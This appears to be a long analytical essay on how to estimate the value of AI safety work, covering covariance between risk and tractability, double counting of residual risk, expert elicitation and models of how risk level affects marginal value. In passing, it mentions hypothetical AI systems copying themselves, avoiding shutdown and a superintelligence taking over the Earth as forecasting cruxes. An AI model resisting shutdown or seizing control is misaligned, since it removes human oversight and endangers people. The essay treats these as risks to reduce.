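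The remaining test is whether people respond equally to good and bad news. Little and Nunnari describe a way to check this, developed by the economist Michael Thaler. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that a model cheats in more than 30% of trials. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells her the real figure is higher than 30%, or tells her it is lower. By her own estimate, a truthful source and a false one were equally likely to send either message, so neither message gives her a reason to change how much she trusts the source. In Thaler's experiments, people tended to trust whichever message suited them.

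It would be hard to know which message each AI researcher wants to hear. A safety researcher might welcome a low rate of cheating because it would suggest AI is less likely to kill her, or a high one because it would vindicate her career. Asking her beforehand which result she hopes for would help, though she might not know or might prefer not to say.

Some real forecasts will allow a rougher check in 2030, when most of the cruxes from the Forecasting Research Institute's project resolve. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned participants said they would worry less if no group found this, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would change their views. Anyone who then changes their view less than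 they said they would will have to explain what else they learned in the meantime.

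## Combining risk and tractability estimates that depend on each other

People choosing a career or awarding a grant have to estimate how much a piece of safety work would lower the risk now, without waiting until 2030 to learn whose beliefs were biased. The obvious method is to multiply the risk by the fraction of it that the work would remove. This gives the wrong answer if the two figures are related and people ignore that, or if the figures are based on different amounts of safety work.

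### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many people who compare causes use the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a quantitative version in late 2014. That version breaks the value of one more person's work into three ratios:

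$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in effort}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in effort}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

The units in the middle cancel, so the equation is true by definition. Suppose AI poses a 20% risk of catastrophe, 2,000 people work on safety, and a 1% increase in their effort would remove 0.1% of the risk. Solving 1% of the problem lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and one more person increases the effort by 0.05%. One extra person therefore lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 percentage points.

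The careers organisation 80,000 Hours scores each factor separately in its guide, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The scale is logarithmic, with two extra points meaning a tenfold difference, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. 80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability", says it is typically the hardest factor to score, and recommends basing the score on a survey of experts where possible.

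When people score risk and tractability separately, they can easily assume without noticing that the two are independent. Someone might take the risk from AI Impacts, where the median researcher said 5%, and the tractability from a different group of experts or from a rule of thumb, such as the one in the title of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Each figure could be a fair summary of its source. But perhaps the people who see a large risk think extra work would barely reduce it, and those who expect extra work to succeed see little risk. The calculation would then combine a risk and a tractability that hardly anyone believes in together.

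### What multiplying the averages leaves out

Let *R* be the risk and *T* the fraction of it that some fixed effort would remove. The effort could be one more researcher or a doubling of the field, as long as it stays the same throughout. The expected reduction in risk is the average of *R* × *T*, which statisticians write as E[*RT*]:

$$E[RT] = E[R]\,E[T] + \text{Cov}(R,T)$$

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if *R* and *T* tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

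Suppose a grant-maker thinks two views are equally likely to be right. In both cases below, the average risk is 45% and the average fraction of risk removed is 10.5%.

| | First view | Second view | Correct average reduction | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, less tractable | 80% risk, 1% removed | 10% risk, 20% removed | 1.4 points | 4.7 points |
| Higher risk, more tractable | 80% risk, 20% removed | 10% risk, 1% removed | 8.05 points | 4.7 points |

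In the first case, the work removes 0.8 points if the first view is right and 2 points if the second is, which averages 1.4. In the second case, it removes 16 or 0.1 points, which averages 8.05. The product of the averages is 4.7 in both cases, which is more than three times the true average in the first case and about 40% below it in the second.

St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, applied this point to the ITN framework and noted that the error has no fixed limit. For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk is 50% and the work would remove half of it, and a 99% chance that both numbers are zero. Each number averages 0.5%, and the product of the averages is 0.0025 percentage points. The true expected reduction is 0.25 points, a hundred times as much.

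St Jules gives AI as a possible example, because how powerful AI becomes probably affects both the stakes and how hard the problem is to solve. If more powerful AI is both more dangerous and harder to align, the covariance between stakes and tractability is negative, and multiplying their averages overstates the value of safety work.

The errors in the table equal about one point and half a point on 80,000 Hours' scale, and 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less between two problems as a close call. Errors of this size would rarely change a comparison between AI safety and a very different cause, but they could easily change a choice between two AI safety projects. When a commenter asked St Jules for examples of decisions an organisation had got wrong because of such biases, he had none involving correlation.

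### An economic model that treats the two as independent

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) modelled how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. He was unsure about most of the inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The extinction risk without mitigation ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of that risk that unlimited spending could eliminate ranged from 0 to 100%. He drew these two values independently of each other.

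The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs, even if people cared nothing for future generations. But in a third of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very low and spending did little to reduce it.

If the two inputs are independent, spending could eliminate an average of 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the highest risks always came with the highest removable shares, the average would be 0.67 points, and if they always came with the lowest, it would be 0.33. The removable risk could therefore double even if the range of each input stayed the same. The 8.1% would not change by the same factor, because optimal spending isn't proportional to removable risk. But someone who thinks the greatest dangers are the least fixable should expect a different answer from Jones's.

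### Applying the identity to the 2021 survey

In Bensinger's 2021 survey of safety researchers, the covariance between risk and avoidable share changes the combined estimate by less than half a percentage point. Across the 43 usable pairs of answers, the average risk was 0.401 and the average avoidable share was 0.746. Multiplying these averages gives 0.299, while multiplying each pair first and then averaging the products gives about 0.295.

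With so few respondents, the correlation is uncertain, and the data are compatible with values from −0.35 to +0.25. This hardly affects the average reduction, which would be between about 27 and 32 points at either end of that range.

Unfortunately, this is weak evidence about ordinary safety work, because most respondents thought the survey's vast imaginary programme would remove a large part of the risk. When almost everyone gives a high value for *T*, it can't vary much in relation to its average. The size of the error depends on exactly that:

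$$\frac{E[RT]}{E[R]\,E[T]} = 1 + r \times \frac{\text{SD}(R)}{E[R]} \times \frac{\text{SD}(T)}{E[T]}$$

Here *r* is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The SD of the avoidable share is only about a third of its average in the 2021 data, but nine-tenths of its average in the grant-maker's two cases.

Opinions about marginal work probably vary more than that. One person may think a hundred more researchers would remove 2% of the risk, while someone else thinks 0.02%. With that much disagreement, even a modest correlation between risk and tractability estimates could matter.

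### Counting the same safety work twice

Most P(doom) figures estimate the risk that remains after the expected safety work, so using one as the risk without any safety work counts the benefit of that work twice.

Maya's no-effort risk is 40%, and she thinks the expected work will remove 37.5% of it, leaving 25%. Suppose a funder knows only the 25% and the 37.5% and multiplies them. The funder concludes that the work removes 9.4 points and leaves a risk of 15.6%. But Maya expects it to remove 15 points, and she has already subtracted them. The funder can recover her starting point by dividing the residual risk by the share that the work leaves behind:

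$$\text{no-effort risk} = \frac{\text{residual risk}}{1 - \text{share removed}} = \frac{25\%}{1 - 0.375} = 40\%$$

The mistake hurts optimists most. Suppose two experts agree on a no-effort risk of 40% but disagree about what the expected work will do:

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Share removed by the expected work | 75% | 10% |
| Residual risk | 10% | 36% |
| True reduction, in their view | 30 points | 4 points |
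| Residual risk × share removed | 7.5 points | 3.6 points |

Double counting reduces the optimist's estimate of what safety work achieves by three quarters, but the pessimist's by only a tenth. As a result, their estimates appear to differ by a factor of about two when they actually differ by a factor of more than seven.

The opposite mistake is to apply an estimate of how much residual risk more work would remove to the no-effort risk. Maya thinks that doubling the expected work would remove 20% of her 25% residual risk, or 5 percentage points. Multiplying that 20% by her no-effort risk of 40% would wrongly give 8 points. 80,000 Hours defines solvability as the fraction of the "remaining problem" that doubling the effort would solve, so residual risk is the right figure to use in its framework.

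Jones's model requires an estimate of the risk with no mitigation. He cites the AI Impacts survey as one reason to take the danger seriously, but he doesn't put its figures directly into the model, and his baseline of 1% is well below them. Anyone who replaced that 1% with the survey's median of 5% would probably be using the risk that remains after expected safety work. If the respondents expected that work to halve the risk, the correct input would be 10%.

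A similar error occurs when the risk and tractability estimates cover different dangers. *ITN 201*, an essay on the pitfalls of such estimates, warns against assessing the importance of a broad mission while counting only one kind of work towards it. Suppose someone puts the total risk from AI at 10%, half from misaligned systems and half from war and misuse. If alignment research would remove 30% of the misalignment risk and none of the rest, it would reduce the total by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying 30% by the total risk gives 3 points, twice the correct figure.

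### Disagreement between experts is not a decision-maker's uncertainty

The grant-maker above thought that one of two views was right. A survey shows how much experts disagree, but it doesn't establish that one of two views is right. How to respond to the disagreement depends on its cause.

Suppose one expert puts the risk at 80% and says 1% of it would be removed, while another says 10% and 20%. If they hold rival theories of how AI works, and each theory is equally likely to be true, the grant-maker should multiply the two numbers within each theory and then average the results, which gives 1.4 percentage points. If both experts are instead making noisy guesses at the same facts, and their errors roughly cancel out, the truth is near the averages, 45% and 10.5%. The best estimate is then the product of those averages, 4.7 percentage points, which is more than three times as large.

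Some of the disagreement about AI is probably noise, such as the effects of mood, and some reflects rival theories, which can persist through weeks of discussion. Asking each expert the same questions again a month later would help separate the two, because noise should change more in that time than a theory does.

The number of experts who hold a view also isn't the probability that it is right, especially if many of them defer to the same people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, *ρ*. Together they are worth

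$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. If *ρ* is 0.3, then 43 experts are worth about three, and no number of additional experts could raise that above 3.3.

Shared errors can also create a covariance that the survey doesn't show. Suppose every expert says the risk is 40% and a project would remove 10% of it. Because they all agree, the covariance between experts is zero and the expected reduction seems to be 4 percentage points. But the grant-maker suspects they have all made the same wrong assumption about when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives sooner than they think, the risk is 60% and the project has time to remove only 5% of it. If it arrives later, the risk is 20% and the project removes 15% of it. The reduction is 3 points in either case, so the expected reduction is also 3 points, even though the average risk and the average share removed match the experts' estimates.

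Feelings could have a similar effect. A commenter on St Jules's essay suggested that people's errors about different factors are often related because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature of something improves people's opinion of its other features, though the commenter later stopped fully endorsing the comment. Someone who admires AI safety as a cause might overrate both the danger and the value of the work, and multiplying the two would compound the exaggeration. Keeping each person's answers together doesn't correct this, because the errors are in the answers.

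### How to ask for the two numbers

A better estimate starts with different questions. The following procedure avoids most of these errors:

1. **Define the outcome and the effort.** For example, the outcome could be extinction or permanent disempowerment because of AI by 2100, and the effort could be twice the safety work that the person now expects.
2. **Ask how hard alignment is likely to be.** Each person gives a probability to each of several levels of difficulty.
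3. **Ask the same person for two risks at each level.** One is the risk with the work they expect, and the other is the risk with the extra effort. Asking for two risks makes the starting point explicit, which a bare percentage reduction doesn't.
4. **Work out the reduction at each level, then average.** The average should give each level the probability that the person gave it.
5. **Combine people last.** The grant-maker averages the reductions, giving less weight to people who seem to be repeating each other.

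Maya might give the answers below, which use the levels of difficulty from Olah's chart. They match her earlier estimates of overall risk, which were 25% with the work she expects and 20% with twice as much.

| Alignment is about as hard as | Probability | Risk with expected work | Risk with twice the work | Share removed | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the steam engine | 40% | 5% | 3% | 40% | 2 |
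| The Apollo programme | 40% | 30% | 20% | 33.3% | 10 |
| Solving P versus NP | 20% | 55% | 54% | 1.8% | 1 |
| **Average, weighted by probability** | | **25%** | **20%** | **29.7%** | **5** |

Multiplying her average risk by her average share removed gives 7.4 points, almost 50% more than the correct 5. The product is too high because doubling the work removes the largest share of the risk in the easy case, where the risk is small, and almost none in the hardest case, where the risk is greatest.

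The question "What fraction of the risk would the work remove?" also has two reasonable answers in this example. Maya could say 20%, because the work lowers her total risk from 25% to 20%. She could also say about 30%, the share she expects it to remove on average across the three levels. Only the 20% gives the right reduction in risk when multiplied by 25%, because it gives more weight to the levels where the risk is high. An interviewer who asks only for the percentage may not know which one she means.

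The speed of AI progress and the response of governments probably affect both numbers too, and a thorough interviewer could ask about them as well as difficulty. But three levels of difficulty, two speeds and two kinds of government response make 12 combinations, each needing a probability and two risks. *ITN 201* favours simple models with few layers, and recommends asking which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction. For AI, a sensible compromise might be to ask about difficulty first, and about the speed of progress only if the person says it would change both answers.

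St Jules suggests a way to check whether this work is needed. The covariance can't be larger in magnitude than the product of the standard deviations of *R* and *T*, so a grant-maker with rough ranges for both can calculate the highest and lowest possible values of the expected reduction. If the grant would be worth making at both values, or at neither, the dependence can't change the decision and the longer interview is unnecessary.

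## Does a higher risk make safety work more or less valuable?

Maya's answers implied that extra work achieves least where alignment is hardest and the risk is greatest. Many people assume instead that greater danger makes safety work more valuable. Four arguments from general principles don't all lead to the same conclusion.

### If work shifts the odds by a fixed amount

The first argument uses log-odds of survival, Yudkowsky's measure of safety work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 95% risk means odds of 19 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If some work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount *δ*, it changes a risk *r* to

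$$r' = \frac{r e^{-\delta}}{1 - r + r e^{-\delta}}$$

Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 cuts a risk of 50% to 37.8%, but it cuts 95% only to 92.0% and 5% only to 3.1%. For a small shift *δ*, a risk *r* falls by about *δ* × *r*(1 − *r*), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. In this model, safety work becomes more valuable as the risk rises to about 50%, then less valuable as it rises further.

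Yudkowsky has said that he worked hardest when he thought humanity had about an even chance of survival, and eased off a little once he thought survival very unlikely. For someone who gives humanity a 0.1% chance, the same shift raises that chance to only 0.16%. By Gowers's arithmetic, that would still save more than five million lives on average.

The shift in log-odds need not be the same size at 95% as at 50%. Log-odds are a natural scale for weighing evidence because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. But safety research is a cause of survival, and causes need not add up in the same way.

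A better justification assumes that survival requires an unknown amount of work. If people's uncertainty about the logarithm of that amount follows a logistic distribution, a type of bell curve, each doubling of effort shifts the log-odds of survival equally. Each extra researcher therefore shifts them less than the last, because one more person is a smaller proportion of a larger field. An expert who puts the risk at 95% may also think that current methods will be useless against superintelligence, in which case she should expect more work on them to shift the log-odds very little.

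In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a different rule, in which safety knowledge lowers the hazard of catastrophe by the same proportion whether the hazard is high or low. The hazard is the chance per month that catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Adding it up over time gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the risk is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

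In Gan's scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by just under half in both cases, but the risk falls by 24 percentage points in the first and only 11 in the second. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results illustrate the rule but don't test it.

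The next table compares the two rules with a third, in which work always removes the same share of the risk. It shows how many percentage points of risk a hypothetical piece of work would remove under each rule. All three rules are set to give the same answer when the risk starts at 50%.

| Risk before | Fixed shift in log-odds | Fixed cut in cumulative hazard | Fixed share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
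| 5% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 7.9 | 23.3 |

The choice of rule makes little difference to someone who puts the risk at 5%, but for someone who puts it at 95%, the choice changes the value of the same work nearly eightfold. Yudkowsky expects a single decisive test, which fits the first rule better than a hazard that builds up month by month would.

### If nobody knows how hard the problem is

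For some problems, people can't say even roughly how much work a solution needs. In Cotton-Barratt's simple model of these problems, each one stays completely unsolved until the total work reaches a threshold *D*, and is then completely solved. As a rough test, he counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range of difficulty contains more than 30% of the probability.

Suppose alignment will take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance for each of the four tenfold ranges in between. More generally, if the difficulty lies between *x* and *y* and is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the chance that *z* units of work are enough is

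$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

The slope of this curve at *z* is 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)), which is the chance, judged before anyone starts, that unit *z* will be the one that succeeds. If researchers have already done *z* units and failed, we also have to divide by the chance of getting that far without success, which is ln(*y*/*z*)/ln(*y*/*x*). That gives

$$P(\text{next unit succeeds}) \approx \frac{1}{z \ln(y/z)}$$

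| Researcher-years already spent | Chance that the next one succeeds | Chance that doubling the total succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,900 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 46,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 30% |

As more people work on alignment without solving it, the next researcher becomes much less likely to be the one who succeeds. Doubling the total effort, however, becomes more likely to succeed, partly because a doubling then involves far more people and partly because the earlier failures have ruled out the easier possibilities.

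The rise in the last column depends on being sure that a million researcher-years would be enough. Suppose instead that there was initially a 50% chance that no amount of work would solve the problem. After 100,000 failed researcher-years, the chance that it is solvable has fallen to 20%, and doubling the total work has only a 6% chance of solving it. Cotton-Barratt raises the same objection to another natural model, the Pareto distribution, because it assumes that every problem has a solution.

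Now suppose that catastrophe follows unless researchers solve alignment before a deadline. The risk is 75% if they will do 1,000 researcher-years of work by then, and 25% if they will do 100,000. As estimated before the work begins, an extra researcher-year is 100 times as likely to prevent the catastrophe in the first case. Safety work is more valuable in this higher-risk case because the risk comes from too little work being done.

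A harder problem, by contrast, makes extra work less valuable. If the total stays at 1,000 researcher-years but the upper limit on difficulty rises from a million to ten billion, the risk rises from 75% to 87.5%, and an extra researcher-year becomes half as likely to turn failure into success. So whether a high P(doom) is a reason to join the field depends on whether it comes from too few researchers, too little time or too hard a problem.

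The threshold is the weakest part of the model. If Leike is right that developers can improve safeguards step by step, unfinished work also lowers the risk. A follow-up essay by Cotton-Barratt covers research areas made up of many separate problems, where progress can be gradual. Researchers also usually know more about a problem than that it is still unsolved. They know, for example, that spending another $100 won't produce a fusion reactor today.

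As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, logarithmic returns, in which every doubling of effort is equally useful, are an assumption added to the ITN framework, though people sometimes treat them as part of it. The framework's definition holds whatever shape the returns take.

### If a dangerous world has a short future

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if humanity then survives for a long time. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is high should therefore put a lower value on reducing it. (Thorstad, the least worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, isn't one of them.)

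In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

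$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. Halving the 20% risk removes ten times as much risk, but with a 20% risk the expected future is only a tenth as long.

If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

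In Thorstad's model, the value of safety work also no longer peaks at 50% risk, as it did in the log-odds argument. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 removes 38% of a 5% risk, 24% of a 50% risk and 3% of a 95% risk, so the value of that reduction is 0.38*v*, 0.24*v* and 0.03*v*. If both arguments are right, higher risk always makes safety work less valuable.

The best reply is that the risk may be high only for a limited period, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level *r*<sub>low</sub>. The gain becomes

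$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r(1-r)^{N-1} \times \frac{v(1-r_{\text{low}})}{r_{\text{low}}}$$

If the later risk is low enough, nearly all the value comes from the second term, the chance of reaching the safe period because of the work. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value, in multiples of *v*, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the later risk is 0.1% per century.

| Risk per century during the dangerous period | 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
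|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

If the dangerous period lasts one century, the value of safety work rises in proportion to the risk. If it lasts ten centuries, higher risk makes the work less valuable at all three levels, because humanity will probably die out later even if it survives this century.

Thorstad agrees that a short dangerous period would rescue the pessimist's case, but he doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. New technology created much of today's danger, and later technology will be more powerful still. He considers three reasons for hope:

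- **Wisdom.** Humanity may learn to handle its powers better. Thorstad thinks nobody has explained how this would lower the risk enough.
- **Wealth.** Richer societies may spend more on safety. The economic model behind this idea assumes that consumption drives the risk, but pessimists mostly blame technology.
- **Space settlement.** People on several planets could survive an asteroid impact on one of them, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars.

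The most important reason for this subject is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance by helping people manage every later risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated for his article. Gan assumes a version of it, because the hazard in the main scenario stops once AI dominates top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, that happens 18 months after AI automates software engineering. For anyone who accepts that timing, the one-century column applies, and a higher risk makes safety work more valuable.

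Thorstad also doubts the "singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. He discussed it in October 2025 on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. Someone who shares his doubts has less reason to expect that AI will soon either destroy humanity or make it safe.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall to almost nothing. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 2.1*v*, or 21 times its value in the simple model. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point by quoting Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving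 for a billion years.

This reply seems right about expected value, but nearly all of that value depends on a 1% possibility. Some people distrust decisions that rest on small chances of enormous gains.

The dispute matters much less to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. In Jones's model, AI poses a single risk over the next decade or so, and future generations have no weight. The best level of safety spending is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk without spending is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Higher risk makes spending more worthwhile in this model because the length of humanity's future has no effect and the share of the risk that spending can remove stays the same.

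### Planning for the cases where work matters

A very pessimistic person could still argue that she should plan for the possibilities in which her work makes a difference. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes this view in reply to the essay in which Yudkowsky proposed the log-odds goal, called survival unattainable and urged people to "die with dignity". The reply accepts the goal for the sake of argument, but calls his framing "demotivating and depressing". Its title refers to card games, where an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a losing player should play as if it might come.

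The logic is sound for choosing between plans, because a situation where no plan can work adds zero to every plan's expected value and so can't change which plan is best.

The chance that alignment is hopeless changes how much the best plan is worth. Suppose that chance is 90%, and a project would remove 10 percentage points of risk if alignment isn't hopeless. The project's expected reduction in risk is one percentage point, and a comparison with work on pandemics should use that figure instead of 10.

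Yudkowsky warns that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. A researcher might assume that alignment is only moderately hard, because otherwise her method is useless. She might then assume that AI companies will adopt the method, governments will give her enough time, nobody will steal the most capable models, and her funding will last. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. By then she is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist, and she may be neglecting work that would help in more likely ones.

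Schemes that make sense only if several unlikely things are true can also do harm when those things aren't true. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne show how even ordinary safety measures might do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk lets her climb higher, so a fall that would have broken a few bones kills her instead. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail one day, a safety measure that delays the first failure may mean the system is more powerful when it fails.

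The argument is much weaker if failure isn't certain, because chalk might get the climber to the top. Cappelen and colleagues also consider other replies, such as limiting the damage or learning from failures, though they think these face serious difficulties. Still, a pessimist who ignores the hopeless cases because her work can't help in them should first make sure that it can't make them worse.

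### Different work for different levels of difficulty

Someone who doubts that technical research will succeed can still think other work would lower the risk. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely enough for alignment. In the intermediate one, alignment needs much more work, and in the pessimistic one, alignment is impossible.

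These roughly match three of the difficulty levels on Olah's chart, although a problem like P versus NP may eventually be solvable. Suppose Maya can either double the expected research or pay for a political campaign that has a 20% chance of winning an enforced slowdown. The slowdown would remove 1, 12 or 30 points of risk, depending on difficulty, so the campaign would remove 0.2, 2.4 or 6 points on average.

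| Alignment is about as hard as | Risk with expected work | Points removed by doubling research | Points removed by the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the steam engine (optimistic) | 5% | 2 | 0.2 |
| The Apollo programme (intermediate) | 30% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Solving P versus NP (pessimistic) | 55% | 1 | 6 |
| **Average with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%** | **25%** | **5** | **2.2** |
| **Average with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%** | **45%** | **2.9** | **4.7** |

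With Maya's original probabilities, research is the better choice, and four of its five points come from the intermediate case. If she becomes more pessimistic about alignment, as in the last row, her P(doom) rises from 25% to 45%. The value of research falls by almost half, but the value of the campaign more than doubles. If a survey covered only technical research, her answers would suggest that she now thinks safety work is less valuable.

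In the optimistic case, neither option achieves much. Her money would probably do more against dangers such as biological weapons, which remain even when AI does what its users want.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses another version of his model to show that weak research can also make a delay more necessary. In this version, a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard near 1% and to delay progress by no more than 12 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in total. Without protection, the hazard from the final model would be about 57 times the limit. Acquiring enough knowledge would take at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power went to safety research.

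If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, gaining the same knowledge would take more than 34 months, and no policy could fulfill both promises. If research were a tenth as productive, gaining that knowledge would take over 14 years.

But in this model, a temporary pause reduces the danger only if research makes progress during it. If alignment is impossible, people will face the same problem when the pause ends, and the only way to avoid it is never to build the most capable systems. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the welfare gained from AI that can do all valuable work with the welfare lost if it destroys humanity. When society can't reduce the risk of doom to zero, the best choice is often not to develop such AI at all. This result assumes that growing wealth can add only so much to people's welfare.

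Jones instead assumes that AI development goes ahead. In his model, if spending could remove at most 20% of the risk rather than 50%, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% of GDP a year to 5.9%.

The speed at which money removes that part of the risk has a less obvious effect. Jones measures it by how much of the removable risk one year's entire GDP would eliminate:

| Removable risk eliminated by a full year's GDP | Best annual spending |
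|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP |

Spending is highest in the middle row because society does better to keep more of its money when spending achieves little, and needs less money to do the job when spending achieves a great deal.

Some work, such as building more capable models in order to study them, is fairly safe if alignment is easy but reckless if it is nearly impossible. Finding out how hard alignment is before committing to a plan is therefore valuable. If Maya could learn this first, she would fund research in the first two cases and the campaign in the third. With her original probabilities, that would remove 6 points of risk on average, compared with 5 if she chose without knowing. With the more pessimistic probabilities, it would remove 6.4 points instead of 4.7.
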